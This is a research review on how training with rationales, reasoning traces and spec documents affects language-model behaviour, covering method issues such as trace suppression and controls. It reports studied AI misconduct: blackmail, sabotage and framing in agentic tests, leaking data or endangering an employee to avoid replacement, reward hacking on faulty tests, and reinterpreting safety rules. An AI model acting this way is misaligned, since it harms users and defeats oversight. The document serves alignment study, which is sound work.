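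The rationale in this example also makes up 90% of the tokens that count towards the loss, so the action may get too little weight. That may be why the only method that reliably gained from rationales in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* kept a strong emphasis on the answers.

Which model writes the training text also matters. In their tests on animal welfare and self-preservation, de la Fuente and Conmy had either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B, the model they were training, rewrite the same first drafts to bring out the reasons. Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites produced stronger behaviour but lowered the model's score more on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. If different models write the rationales and the behaviour-only examples, the comparison mixes the effect of the reasons with the effect of which model wrote the text.

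Finally, each arm needs several training seeds, because identical data can produce very different models. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included answers fitting Adolf Hitler's biography. With a system prompt about being funny when role-playing, some copies never gave their name as Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of replies. A comparison of one model from each arm could easily mistake such luck for an effect of the rationales. (How many seeds are enough depends on the size of the effect and on the claim.)

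### Anthropic's experiments with ethical explanations

Kutasov and colleagues' May 2026 experiments are the best-known evidence that reasons add something to examples. They mainly measured how often, on average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The rate was 22% before the extra training.

They first trained on scenarios similar to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of these, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A judge model selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on them reduced misconduct only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the model that scored responses in Anthropic's ordinary training worked even less well.

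For the next datasets, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt while generating the responses. The best version told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant declined. The responses contained more explicit reasoning about ethics, and misconduct fell to about 3%.

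In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should have more freedom to act without human approval, and Claude gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the transcripts with ethical reasoning. The model trained on advice also had the best overall misconduct score in a broader automated assessment, which suggests that the training improved more than its performance on these tests.

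| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | None | 22% |
| Declined temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Declined temptations with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice format had little effect by itself. To produce the dataset, Claude drafted and revised the users' questions, answered them, and then rewrote each answer while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without the final rewrite, misconduct was 19%, close to where it started. Without the question revisions, it was 2%, within the margin of error. So nearly all the benefit depended on the changes the rewrite made to the answers.

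Claude's separate thinking mode was off in all these datasets, so "reasoning" here means the visible explanation in the reply. The experiments therefore do not show what happens when a developer trains on private traces, and their main comparison is not between models with and without a chain of thought.

The comparison also did not isolate the effect of the explanations. The transcripts behind the 15% result contained some reasons too. In one sample, an assistant that assesses damage to boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because this would compromise its integrity. The actions may also have differed. In a sample written under the added instructions, the assistant does more than decline to cheat: it plans to record the problem openly, object to an unfair performance measure and raise it through proper channels. Kutasov and colleagues found similar results when they cut a subset of the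 datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of examples is unlikely to explain the difference. The length and quality of the responses could still have differed.

Deleting the instructions adds a further complication, because a model trained on responses written under an ethical instruction it never sees may learn to act as if that instruction were always there. Its explanations would be one of several signs of this. In one of Anthropic's own variants, placing an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses during training lowered misconduct further, which suggests that the surrounding prompt matters.

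Deleting the explanations from the transcripts behind the 3% result, while leaving every action unchanged, would give a cleaner comparison. The advice data is harder to edit this way because the advice is itself the behaviour, and deleting its reasons leaves only a bare recommendation. Even a clean pair of models would not show whether explanations work by changing the weights or by guiding individual decisions, since both models could still write out reasons during the tests.

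Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In their first experiment with stories, the comparison model skipped that stage, so it was trained on less text and fewer reasons. They say that any stories showing AI as kind and ethical might have worked.

### The same answers with and without their traces

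Dubiński and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison in an experiment on *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes bad behaviour look acceptable, in the hope that the model will not generalise from it. Their training data consisted of confident wrong answers to trivia questions, and the instruction presented these as a game. A model trained this way usually behaves well unless the prompt contains the same instruction, in which case it may give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

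They wanted to know whether traces in the training data would weaken this reaction. A trace might include an innocent reason for the lie, such as that the user wants an incorrect answer. Qwen3-32B wrote all the training answers, and the experimenters fine-tuned a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on them. The misconduct rates were 18.4% in the baseline, 6.3% with the traces removed and 3.1% with the traces kept.

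Reasoning may not account for the whole fall from 18.4% to 3.1%, because the 18.4% baseline came from an earlier experiment and differs in other ways.

| | Baseline | Traces removed | Traces kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's thinking mode while it wrote the answers | Off | On | On |
| Length of the answers | At most 8 words | At least 20 words | At least 20 words |
| Trace in the training data | None | Empty thinking tags | Full trace |
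| Misaligned answers under the training instruction | 18.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |

Only the last two columns have the same answers, so only the fall from 6.3% to 3.1% measures what the traces added. The larger fall, from 18.4% to 6.3%, occurred without any traces in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the format, with its empty tags, may have had an effect, but the longer answers are at least as plausible a cause.

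The smaller difference is still informative about the route. Thinking was off during the tests, so DeepSeek could not write a trace before answering, whichever data it had learned from. If the difference is real, it came from weight-level shaping or latent reasoning. It rests on three models per dataset, though, and it did not appear when the experimenters reversed the two models. Qwen3-32B, trained on DeepSeek's full traces, gave misaligned answers 17.0% of the time, compared with 15% to 16% in the baselines. (The paper's main text calls this a weaker version of the same effect, but its appendix reports no reduction.)

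Which model wrote the answers affected DeepSeek's rate more than the traces did. DeepSeek's rate was 2.1% after training on its own short wrong answers and 18.4% after training on Qwen's. Qwen's rate was nearly the same for both sources, at 15.1% and 16.1%.

### Honest solutions with suspicious reasoning

If good reasons can improve a model more than good actions alone, bad reasons might make it worse even when every action is good. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tested this with programming tasks. Each task had several test cases, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating the wrong one as a special case. The experimenters counted this as *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the job properly.

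They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this required special exceptions, and it hacked 28% of the time. They then generated ten solutions per task, discarded every hack and checked many of the rest by hand. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the trace that came before it. They deleted the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples.

The trained model hacked more often than before on new tasks of the same kind. When the experimenters left the instruction in the training prompts, hacking fell. The increase therefore came from pairing the completions with prompts that lacked the instruction, and the traces were probably responsible. In half of them the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it noted that a test case was wrong. In a typical suspicious trace, the model considered making an exception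 for the faulty case and then decided against it.

When the experimenters trained other models on the same data, whether hacking rose or fell depended on the starting model. It rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. In every model, however, hacking ended up higher than in the matched arm, which was trained with the instruction left in place.

Several readers asked for a control model trained on the programs without the traces. If hacking still rose, something in the honest programs would have to be causing it, perhaps a hidden statistical pattern that one model can pass to another. If the rise disappeared, the traces would be necessary for it. One reader predicted that it would mostly disappear. The experimenters agreed that the control would be valuable, but their post and the discussion below it contain no result, and none appears to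 have been published since, as of late 2026.

That control would still not show whether the traces change the model's weights or guide its individual decisions. The fine-tuned model may hack more because it now writes suspicious traces and then acts consistently with them, as another reader suggested. A model trained on programs alone might hack less because it stops writing traces. Masking part of the loss would give a fairer comparison. One arm would keep the traces in the text but compute the loss only on the program, while another would compute it only on the trace. If hacking rose only in the second arm, learning to write such traces would be enough to cause the rise.

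### When the behaviour-only model stops writing traces

Training a model on answers alone can teach it not to write out its reasoning. Each example shows a question followed directly by an answer, so the model lowers its loss by skipping the reasoning trace. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured how quickly this happens. They fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate trace, and counted how often each model still wrote a complete, non-empty trace.

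On new chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing valid traces entirely, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. An experimenter who checked only the answers would have missed this. The failure also spread to other subjects. On school maths problems, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace only 60% of the time. Its accuracy was 80% overall and 98% when it wrote a valid trace.

This would spoil a comparison with a rationale-trained model. If the behaviour-only model writes nothing, its trace R0 is empty, and a trace swap would compare having a trace with having none. The indirect effect would then include the benefit of extra computation as well as that of the reasons. The behaviour-only model might also blackmail more often because it had stopped reasoning through the situation, which would exaggerate the total effect of the rationales.

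Small formatting choices can affect whether this happens. A training example without a trace can either include an empty pair of thinking tags or omit the tags. When Twist and colleagues omitted them, Llama-R1-8B stopped writing valid traces on chemistry questions, but with empty tags it still wrote them 71% of the time. Qwen3-8B did better on the maths problems without the tags, even though empty tags are its default, so using a model's default format doesn't guarantee a better result.

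Loss masking keeps the empty thinking tags in the training example but excludes that region's tokens from the loss, so the model learns the answer without learning to leave the trace empty. With masking, Llama-R1-8B wrote valid traces for 62% of chemistry questions, up from none in its default format, and Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B also kept far more of their traces. Masking does not actively teach the model to reason, and it worked less well for Olmo-3-7B, which often began traces without finishing them.

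The alternative is to give the behaviour-only model traces to learn from. Twist and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write traces for the chemistry data. This kept the rate of valid traces near 100% for Llama-R1-8B, but Olmo-3-7B produced valid traces on only 22% of the maths problems. In a study of rationales, the new traces must also leave out the reasons under test, and their author must be matched across the arms.

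Whichever method they use, experimenters should report each arm's rate of valid traces alongside its misconduct rate. Average trace length is not a substitute because, as *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) notes, it mixes how often a model reasons with how long it reasons when it does. A model that writes 1,000 tokens half the time and nothing otherwise has the same average as one that always writes 500, but only the first will often supply an empty trace in a swap. Discarding the runs without a trace does not fix the comparison, because the scenarios in which a model still reasons may be the ones where it was least likely to misbehave.

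## Training on reasons that the model cannot read when it decides

An experimenter can train a model on reasons without giving it any to read when it decides. One way is to put the rationale after the answer in every training example, so that the model learns to answer before it explains. Another is to put the reasons only in separate training documents and leave those documents out of the prompt during testing.

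When the answer comes first, the experimenter can stop the model before it writes the explanation. If a model trained on answers and explanations still does better than one trained on answers alone, the improvement must have come through the weights. In mediation analysis, this difference is the controlled direct effect of training on explanations, with the trace held empty.

Such a result proves that changes to the weights can be enough to shape a model's decisions without a written trace. Written reasons may still guide individual decisions when the model is free to produce them. The result also doesn't rule out latent reasoning, in which the model works through reasons internally without writing them down.

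Training a model on documents that contain reasons is a less reliable way to keep it from reading those reasons when it decides. The model may write them out in its own reasoning trace unless the experimenter also makes it answer directly.

### Explanations after the answer

The clearest early evidence comes from *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns from text written by a larger "teacher". Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, had a 7-billion-weight teacher write rationales for the correct answers to common-sense questions. They then fine-tuned three students, each with about 2 billion weights or fewer, on the answers and rationales. The table shows the results for one student, GPT-2, on one set of questions.

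| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 63.1% |
| Rationale before the answer | 67.2% |
| Rationale before the answer, words shuffled | 34.6% |
| Rationale after the answer | 70.9% |
| Rationale after the answer, words shuffled | 69.6% |

All three students did better with the rationale after the answer than before it, on all three sets of questions. Shuffling a rationale that came before the answer always made the student less accurate than one trained on answers only. Shuffling a rationale that came after the answer lowered accuracy by at most 3 points, and the student was always more accurate than the one trained on answers only.

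Students that wrote scrambled text after their answers were almost unaffected, so training on it did little harm in itself. The harm came from writing the scrambled text first and then answering with it in context. The benefit of rationales placed after the answer came entirely through training.

However, the size of the collapse is a poor measure of how much a coherent argument helps. Guessing would score about 50% on QuaRel, a set of two-choice questions, but students that wrote shuffled rationales before their answers scored between 21% and 45%, probably because they often failed to give a usable answer. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this happen in a related test in which they replaced many of the rationale's words with a mask symbol. The students wrote long strings of mask symbols until they ran out of space.

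They also looked for the effect inside GPT-2, using a tool that estimates the network's most probable answer at each layer. They compared the versions on questions that all of them got right. In 80% of these cases, the version trained with rationales after the answer gave the correct answer a probability above 0.6 from layer 32 onwards. The version trained on answers alone did not reach that level until layer 44. Learning to write the explanation apparently changed how the network arrived at the answer.

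But the *reasons* probably did not cause this change, because a shuffled rationale contains no argument. One example question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, and the rationale says that bodybuilders typically have more strength. Shuffling destroys the inference but leaves "strength" close to "bodybuilders" and the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues also tried keeping only the few words of the rationale that contributed most to the answer, according to a method that traces a network's output back to its inputs. GPT-2 then scored 71.3%, slightly more than with the full rationale, and 71.2% when they shuffled those words too. Words selected by a simpler method based on word similarity raised the score to only 63.8%, so the choice of words mattered.

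A model might therefore learn to decline blackmail from the vocabulary of the rationales without learning why coercion is wrong. This inference is tentative, because word associations help more with common-sense quizzes than with ethical dilemmas, and these student models were very small by current standards.

### Learning the explanation without the answer

The students in that study also trained on the answers. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) removed that part of the training in *Post-Reasoning*. They gave models about 3,500 maths problems with the correct answers and had each model write its own justifications. They then fine-tuned the model with the answer masked, so only the justification counted towards the loss.

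For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models with the answer tokens included in the loss. They used three models, three benchmarks and three training seeds. Accuracy was 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher with the answer masked in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. So training on the answers was unnecessary, and here it seems to have reduced accuracy.

It is less clear whether training on the justifications helped. Sin and colleagues had already found that an instruction could improve answers without any training. Telling models to state the final answer immediately and then justify it, rather than only to state it, raised accuracy in about 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. The next table shows the average accuracy of the three models from the masking experiment.

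| Benchmark | Untrained, answer only | Untrained, told to justify afterwards | Trained on answer and justification | Trained on justification only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 10 (school maths competition) | 16.3% | 19.8% | 18.8% | 20.0% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 41.5% | 44.0% | 41.5% | 44.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 50.1% | 51.2% | 49.3% | 51.3% |

Training on justifications alone did almost no better than the instruction without training. Training on both justifications and answers did worse than the instruction in all nine combinations, so most of the gap between the two training methods comes from the damage done by training on answers. Training on justifications may still have a small benefit, since it beat the instruction in 73% of combinations in a wider comparison of ten models. Even so, the nine-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence for weight-level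 shaping than it first appears.

The instruction improved the model's answers, even though the weights were the same and the model had written no reasons when it answered. Sin and colleagues suggest that a network computes information at one token that it will need for later ones, so having to justify an answer changes how the model computes it. If they are right, putting the rationale after the answer would prevent the model from reading it when deciding, but the need to produce it could still affect the decision through latent reasoning.

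The instruction was also tested with other follow-up tasks on three models, to check whether the content of the later text matters. On GPQA, average accuracy was 33.7% when the models gave only an answer, 32.6% when they then had to write a summary, 34.5% when they had to state their confidence, and 35.9% when they had to justify the answer. But on MMLU-Pro, asking for a summary produced about half the gain of asking for a justification, so part of the effect may come from having to write more text, whatever its content.

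### Explanations in separate documents

Documents allow a different test, in which the examples of behaviour stay the same and only the explanation changes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran this test with preferences about cheese. A *model spec* is a developer's written account of how a model should behave. *Midtraining* comes between a model's initial training on large amounts of text and its later fine-tuning, and here it used synthetic documents that discussed the spec.

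The experimenters wrote two specs that explained the same preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One said that the preferences came from valuing affordable things, and the other that they came from valuing American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

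The fine-tuning data were the same, so the difference must have come from the documents' effect on the weights. The documents may have changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations by giving it a reason for the preferences. Or they may simply have made the model favor cheap or American things more, with or without the cheese conversations. Li and colleagues found that documents and cheese conversations together had more effect than documents alone, which supports the first explanation.

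Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) approximately repeated the experiment on six models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* and found weaker support. They calculated the interaction between the documents and the cheese conversations, which is positive if the documents had more effect on models that also trained on the conversations. Of the twelve results (two values in each of six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In three models, the pro-America documents produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them. Each result comes from one training seed.

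Either way, the documents had their effect through the weights. But only a positive interaction supports the more ambitious claim that documents can give a model reasons for the behavior shown in the examples. On current evidence, this interaction occurs in some models but not in others.

### Adding documents to reasoning traces

Li and colleagues also tested a more serious behaviour, using an evaluation that resembled the blackmail test. The model could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. Their spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They midtrained the models on documents about this spec, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that followed it, either with or without reasoning traces.

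| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with traces | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations without traces | Below 48% | Below 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with traces | 5% | 7% |

The study's best-known results are falls in misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, but these combine the effects of documents, conversations and traces. Compared with training on conversations and traces alone, adding the documents lowered misconduct from 48% to 5% in the first model and from 14% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. When Baines and colleagues retested the published models, they measured falls from 48% to 3% and from 14% to 11%. Most of the improvement in Qwen3-32B could therefore be achieved without the documents.

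In both models, training on documents and then on conversations without traces worked better than training on conversations with traces. Developers can therefore leave traces out of the training data and still get the benefit, which is useful if they want to monitor traces and worry that training on them would make the traces less faithful to the model's reasoning.

Traces may still have played a part in the decisions, even though they were left out of training. Li and colleagues conclude that documents can teach a model aligned reasoning without direct training on traces. If the model then writes out that reasoning before it acts, reasons it met only in documents may influence the decision through that text as well as through the model's weights.

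Documents and traces also seem to teach some of the same things. Training on documents reduced the amount of fine-tuning data Qwen3-32B needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 60 when that data had no traces, but only about 10 when it did. With enough data, fine-tuning on traces alone brought misconduct close to zero, and adding the documents made no visible difference. This resembles the overlapping case in mediation analysis, where either route is enough. However, these comparisons used one training seed, and rates near zero leave little room for improvement.

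### Explanations compared with longer rules

Li and colleagues then tested whether documents need to explain anything. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first stated only the rules and the behaviour they required. The second added the values behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many narrower ones, until it was as long as the second. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, and all their fine-tuning data included traces.

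Both longer specs reduced misaligned actions compared with the bare rules, so more detailed rules can provide some of the benefit of explanations. The advantage of explanations was clearest in policy misuse, Li and colleagues' term for when a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
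| Rules divided into more specific rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with the values behind them | 2% | 0% |

This tests reasons better than shuffling words does, because the control is coherent text of the same length on the same subject. The result suggests that a model can learn something from an explanation that it does not learn from further instructions. But policy misuse is a fault in the reasoning that models write, so the result concerns the arguments in their traces. The explanations changed the weights, and the changed weights produced different traces. This comparison can't show whether those traces then changed the models' actions.

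### Reasons that a model can recite but does not follow

The effects of training on documents can also be fragile. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to jobs. Some documents described clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others described clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained models on one set or the other, then taught them the task with 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. They then tested the models on cases where the policies led to different choices.

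The documents had a large effect at first. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter in 90% of cases after training on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew in 92% after training on the other documents. But when 2% of the 8,192 examples (164 examples) favoured the opposite policy, those rates fell to 13% and 46%, despite 190 million tokens of midtraining.

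The charter model could still explain and endorse the charter about as well as before. Questions about its principles would therefore not have revealed that it had stopped acting on them. (The charter is mostly a procedure for ranking crews, so this is a test of learned rules and motives more than of ethical explanations.)

Documents did provide some protection in another of their tests, which used the spec on self-preservation. When 2% of the fine-tuning conversations contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 31% of cases with the documents and 65% without them. With the documents and no contradictory conversations, it misbehaved in 6% of cases.

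The effect of the charter documents also depends on how the model is trained afterwards. In a separate experiment with a Gemma model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned the task from examples, but by only 8 points when it learned by reinforcement learning without reasoning traces. When the model could reason in writing, it often discussed the charter in its traces and sometimes quoted it word for word, but then frequently chose the cheapest crew anyway. Finding a learned reason in a trace is therefore not enough to show that the reason guided that decision.

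OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a largely negative result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that choose the right action, which also explained why the AIs avoided the alternative. It trained another copy on documents about AIs that choose the wrong action. Both copies then went through reasoning training with no safety content. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents' subject, the first copy gave somewhat better answers. On tests in which the models acted as agents, neither copy differed significantly from a model that had not been trained on the documents.

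On a blackmail test, both copies behaved better than the model without documents, and the copy with good examples did best. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. That would fit the distillation results, in which the presence of relevant words mattered more than the argument.

The negative result conflicts less with the work on model specs than it seems to. Li and colleagues found that documents and fine-tuning together had a much larger effect than either alone, and OpenAI's models were not fine-tuned on good behaviour. Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs did reduce blackmail, so the content of the documents probably matters as well. OpenAI also prompted its models to reason before every answer, so its tests cannot show whether the documents had changed what the models would do without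 reasoning first.

### Safety critiques that move into the trace

A rationale that always follows the answer in training can still appear before the answer later. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models only to criticise answers they had already given. Three open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights answered harmful and harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4 then assessed each answer against a list of safety concerns, explained its assessment and judged the answer safe or unsafe. For each harmful request they kept, the researchers selected one safe and one unsafe answer.

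They fine-tuned the models on about 6,000 of these critiques, with the loss

loss = − average of log p(c | S, x, y),

where S is the list of safety concerns, *x* is the request, *y* is the model's own answer and *c* is the critique. No part of the loss rewarded the model for giving a safe answer. The models nevertheless gave safer answers afterwards, particularly to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) of kinds that had not appeared in training. Zhang and colleagues report that this worked better than fine-tuning on examples of safe answers.

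They had expected a difference, because ordinary safety training did not seem to teach models to recognise unsafe answers. It reduced harmful answers, but one model became steadily worse at judging whether an answer was safe, and another stayed close to chance. Training on critiques directly taught models to judge safety and improved their answers as a side effect.

Zhang and colleagues describe the result as internalised safety understanding, and the safety standard must have entered the weights. But these models write a trace before they answer, and after the training they began to check the safety of their responses in that trace without being prompted, even though such text had come after the answer in training. The safer answers could therefore come from a changed disposition, from the new checks, or from both. To find out, an experimenter would have to stop the models from writing the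 checks and see whether their answers stayed safe.

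## Suppressing the reasoning trace

*Suppression* means preventing a model from writing a trace before it answers or acts. It could show whether Zhang and colleagues' models gave safer answers because of their written safety checks. To study rationales, an experimenter suppresses the traces of both the rationale-trained model and the behaviour-only model, then measures how much of the usual gap between them remains. In mediation analysis, the remaining gap is the controlled direct effect with an empty trace.

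Suppressing the reasoning trace takes little compute and often needs no access to a model's weights. However, models often continue reasoning elsewhere in the reply, and every method of suppression changes something besides the trace.

### Four ways to remove a trace

Many recent models have a built-in switch that turns thinking off. Developers usually create it by fine-tuning the model on examples with and without traces, with a marker in the prompt to distinguish them. The model has therefore been trained to answer without a trace, but on different answers from the ones with traces. Turning thinking off may also change the reply's style or how cautious it is.

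Users can't turn off the reasoning in some models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model with its reasoning turned off, but OpenAI has no plans to offer that setting to users.

A second method is to insert an empty reasoning block, which has opening and closing markers but nothing between them. This is normal for a model such as Qwen3, which leaves the block empty when thinking is off, but unfamiliar to a model that has always written a trace. A stronger version, a forced opening, also supplies the first words of the answer. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, used one on Gemini 3 Pro, whose reasoning can't be turned off. Redwood's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* warns that the forced opening may lower performance because it is so unlike the model's training.

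An experimenter can also instruct the model to answer without reasoning. This works with any model's format, but the model may reason anyway, and the instruction changes the prompt. In the blackmail test, telling an assistant to act without thinking might suggest that speed matters more than care.

The last method is to limit the number of tokens the model can write. A one-token limit leaves no room for reasons, but it also prevents longer actions, such as writing an email. A looser limit may cut the trace off halfway, leaving the first few reasons in place, or cut off the action itself.

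All four methods also reduce computation, because the network runs once for every token it writes.

### Models that keep reasoning

In *Thinking Inertia* (October 2026), Lei, Lin and colleagues tested whether such controls work. They gave six models yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions under six settings. Two settings encouraged reasoning, and the other four turned thinking off or to its minimum. Of those four, one also added a mild instruction, one a strict instruction and one a forced opening.

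In one question, the model must find the area of a rectangle from its diagonal, given that the rectangle is twice as long as it is wide. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-32B produced an empty trace but worked through the Pythagorean theorem in its visible reply before giving the answer.

This was typical of open-ended questions. The table shows how often the six models wrote at least one step of inference, and the accuracy of the four that Lei and colleagues tested with a forced opening.

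| Question type | Written inference, thinking off | Written inference, strict instruction | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, strict instruction | Accuracy, forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.2% | 0.1% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple-choice | 45.6% | 5.4% | 77.7% | 72.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% | 83.8% | 71.6% | 32.8% |

Turning thinking off barely reduced written reasoning on open-ended questions. When the strict instruction told models to give the final answer directly without any reasoning, 62% of replies still contained reasoning, and the instruction lowered accuracy.

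The type of question affects whether a model replies with just an answer, even when the content stays the same. Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, a set of maths questions in three forms. The model replied with just an answer 10.5% of the time when the questions were multiple-choice, 62.5% when it had to say whether a proposed answer was right, and never when it had to produce the answer itself.

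The blackmail test is open-ended. The model has to decide what to do and then write emails, so even with thinking off, it may explain its reasons in the reply before it acts. An experimenter could offer a fixed list of actions instead, but the list would have to mention blackmail, which might change how often the model chooses it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had found the same problem earlier, in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. They turned thinking off in three Qwen3 models, and another model judged that 92% to 100% of the replies contained reasoning, depending on the Qwen3 model and the set of questions. The prompt may have contributed, because the one example they print asks the model to reason step by step. But Lei and colleagues got a similar result without asking for steps.

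Wang and colleagues also trained models from the same starting point on different data. One learned only from answers without traces, and another from a mix of examples with and without them. The table shows their results on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. The last column gives the total count, across all replies, of words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often mark a change of mind.

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | "Wait" and similar words |
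|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without traces | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
| Trained on the mixture, thinking off | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |
| Trained on the mixture, thinking on | 86.1% | 4,539 | 105,655 |

With thinking off, the mixed model still wrote long chains of reasoning in its replies, so an experimenter who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that it could do most of its reasoning silently. The same model wrote much less of this reasoning on a set of harder competition problems, where it used only one word that signaled reasoning. One benchmark therefore can't show whether a switch for turning thinking off works in general.

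Wang and colleagues reduced the leak by training on traces first and adding answers without traces later, and by using different questions for the two kinds of example. An experimenter who trains both arms from scratch could do this, but extra training on a finished model would change the weights under study.

### Checking that the reasoning has gone

An empty trace or a short reply is not enough evidence that suppression worked, since a single equation can contain the decisive step. Lei and colleagues used three stricter checks:

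- the share of replies that contain nothing but the answer;
- how closely any text before the answer relates to the question, according to a model that compares meanings;
- whether that text contains a step of inference, according to a judge model that sees only the question and the text.

The second check can't identify reasoning by itself, because a model that just repeats the question will score highly. The third is the most useful. Five people labelled a sample of 600 replies, and on average they agreed with the judge on 98.8% of them.

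For a test of ethical behaviour, the judge would need a different standard. A phrase such as "because that would be coercion" contains little inference, but it may be the reason the model learned in training. The judge should look for any reason for or against the action, including reasons inside the action. For example, a model could write half an email, explain why it shouldn't send the email, and then change course.

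Developers of commercial models may hide the trace, so experimenters have to rely on the number of reasoning tokens that the service reports. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, this number was zero for all 71,000 samples in one set of tests. Such reports may be incomplete. Redwood Research thought there was a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned in its tests but the service carrying the replies failed to pass the reasoning on.

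Experimenters should report the results of these checks for each arm. If the rationale-trained model still produces explanations and the behaviour-only model does not, suppression has removed the reasoning trace from only one arm.

### Controls for length and computation

An experimenter can separate the effect of a trace's content from that of its length by replacing the trace with filler, such as a list of numbers. But filler can itself improve accuracy. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition maths problems from 45% to 51% when the model answered without a trace. Repeating the question had a similar effect. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* found no benefit for the older models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

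Filler can also lower accuracy. In the tests of GPT-6 Astra, 500 numbers after the question raised accuracy on competition maths by 12 percentage points, but ten numbers lowered accuracy by 14 points on a small set of questions about strategic scheming. An experimenter therefore can't assume that filler has no effect in a test of behaviour, and should give it to both arms.

A second control is coherent text on the same subject that gives no reasons, such as a factual summary of the emails. Both controls should be as long as the trace the model normally writes in that scenario. If the models in the two arms write traces of different lengths, each model should be tested with controls of both lengths.

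Suppose an experimenter adds these controls to the blackmail example, with the following invented misconduct rates.

| Text before the action | Behaviour-only model | Rationale-trained model | Benefit of rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Factual summary | 42% | 15% | 27 points |
| Filler | 43% | 22% | 21 points |
| Nothing | 45% | 27% | 18 points |

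Removing the trace lowers the benefit by 17 points. Filler restores 3 of them, which suggests that space and format matter a little. The factual summary restores another 6. The remaining 8 points depend on something else in the models' own traces, possibly the reasons.

Some of those 8 points may also come from step-by-step computation, because the fixed text is as long as a trace but can't contain the model's intermediate results.

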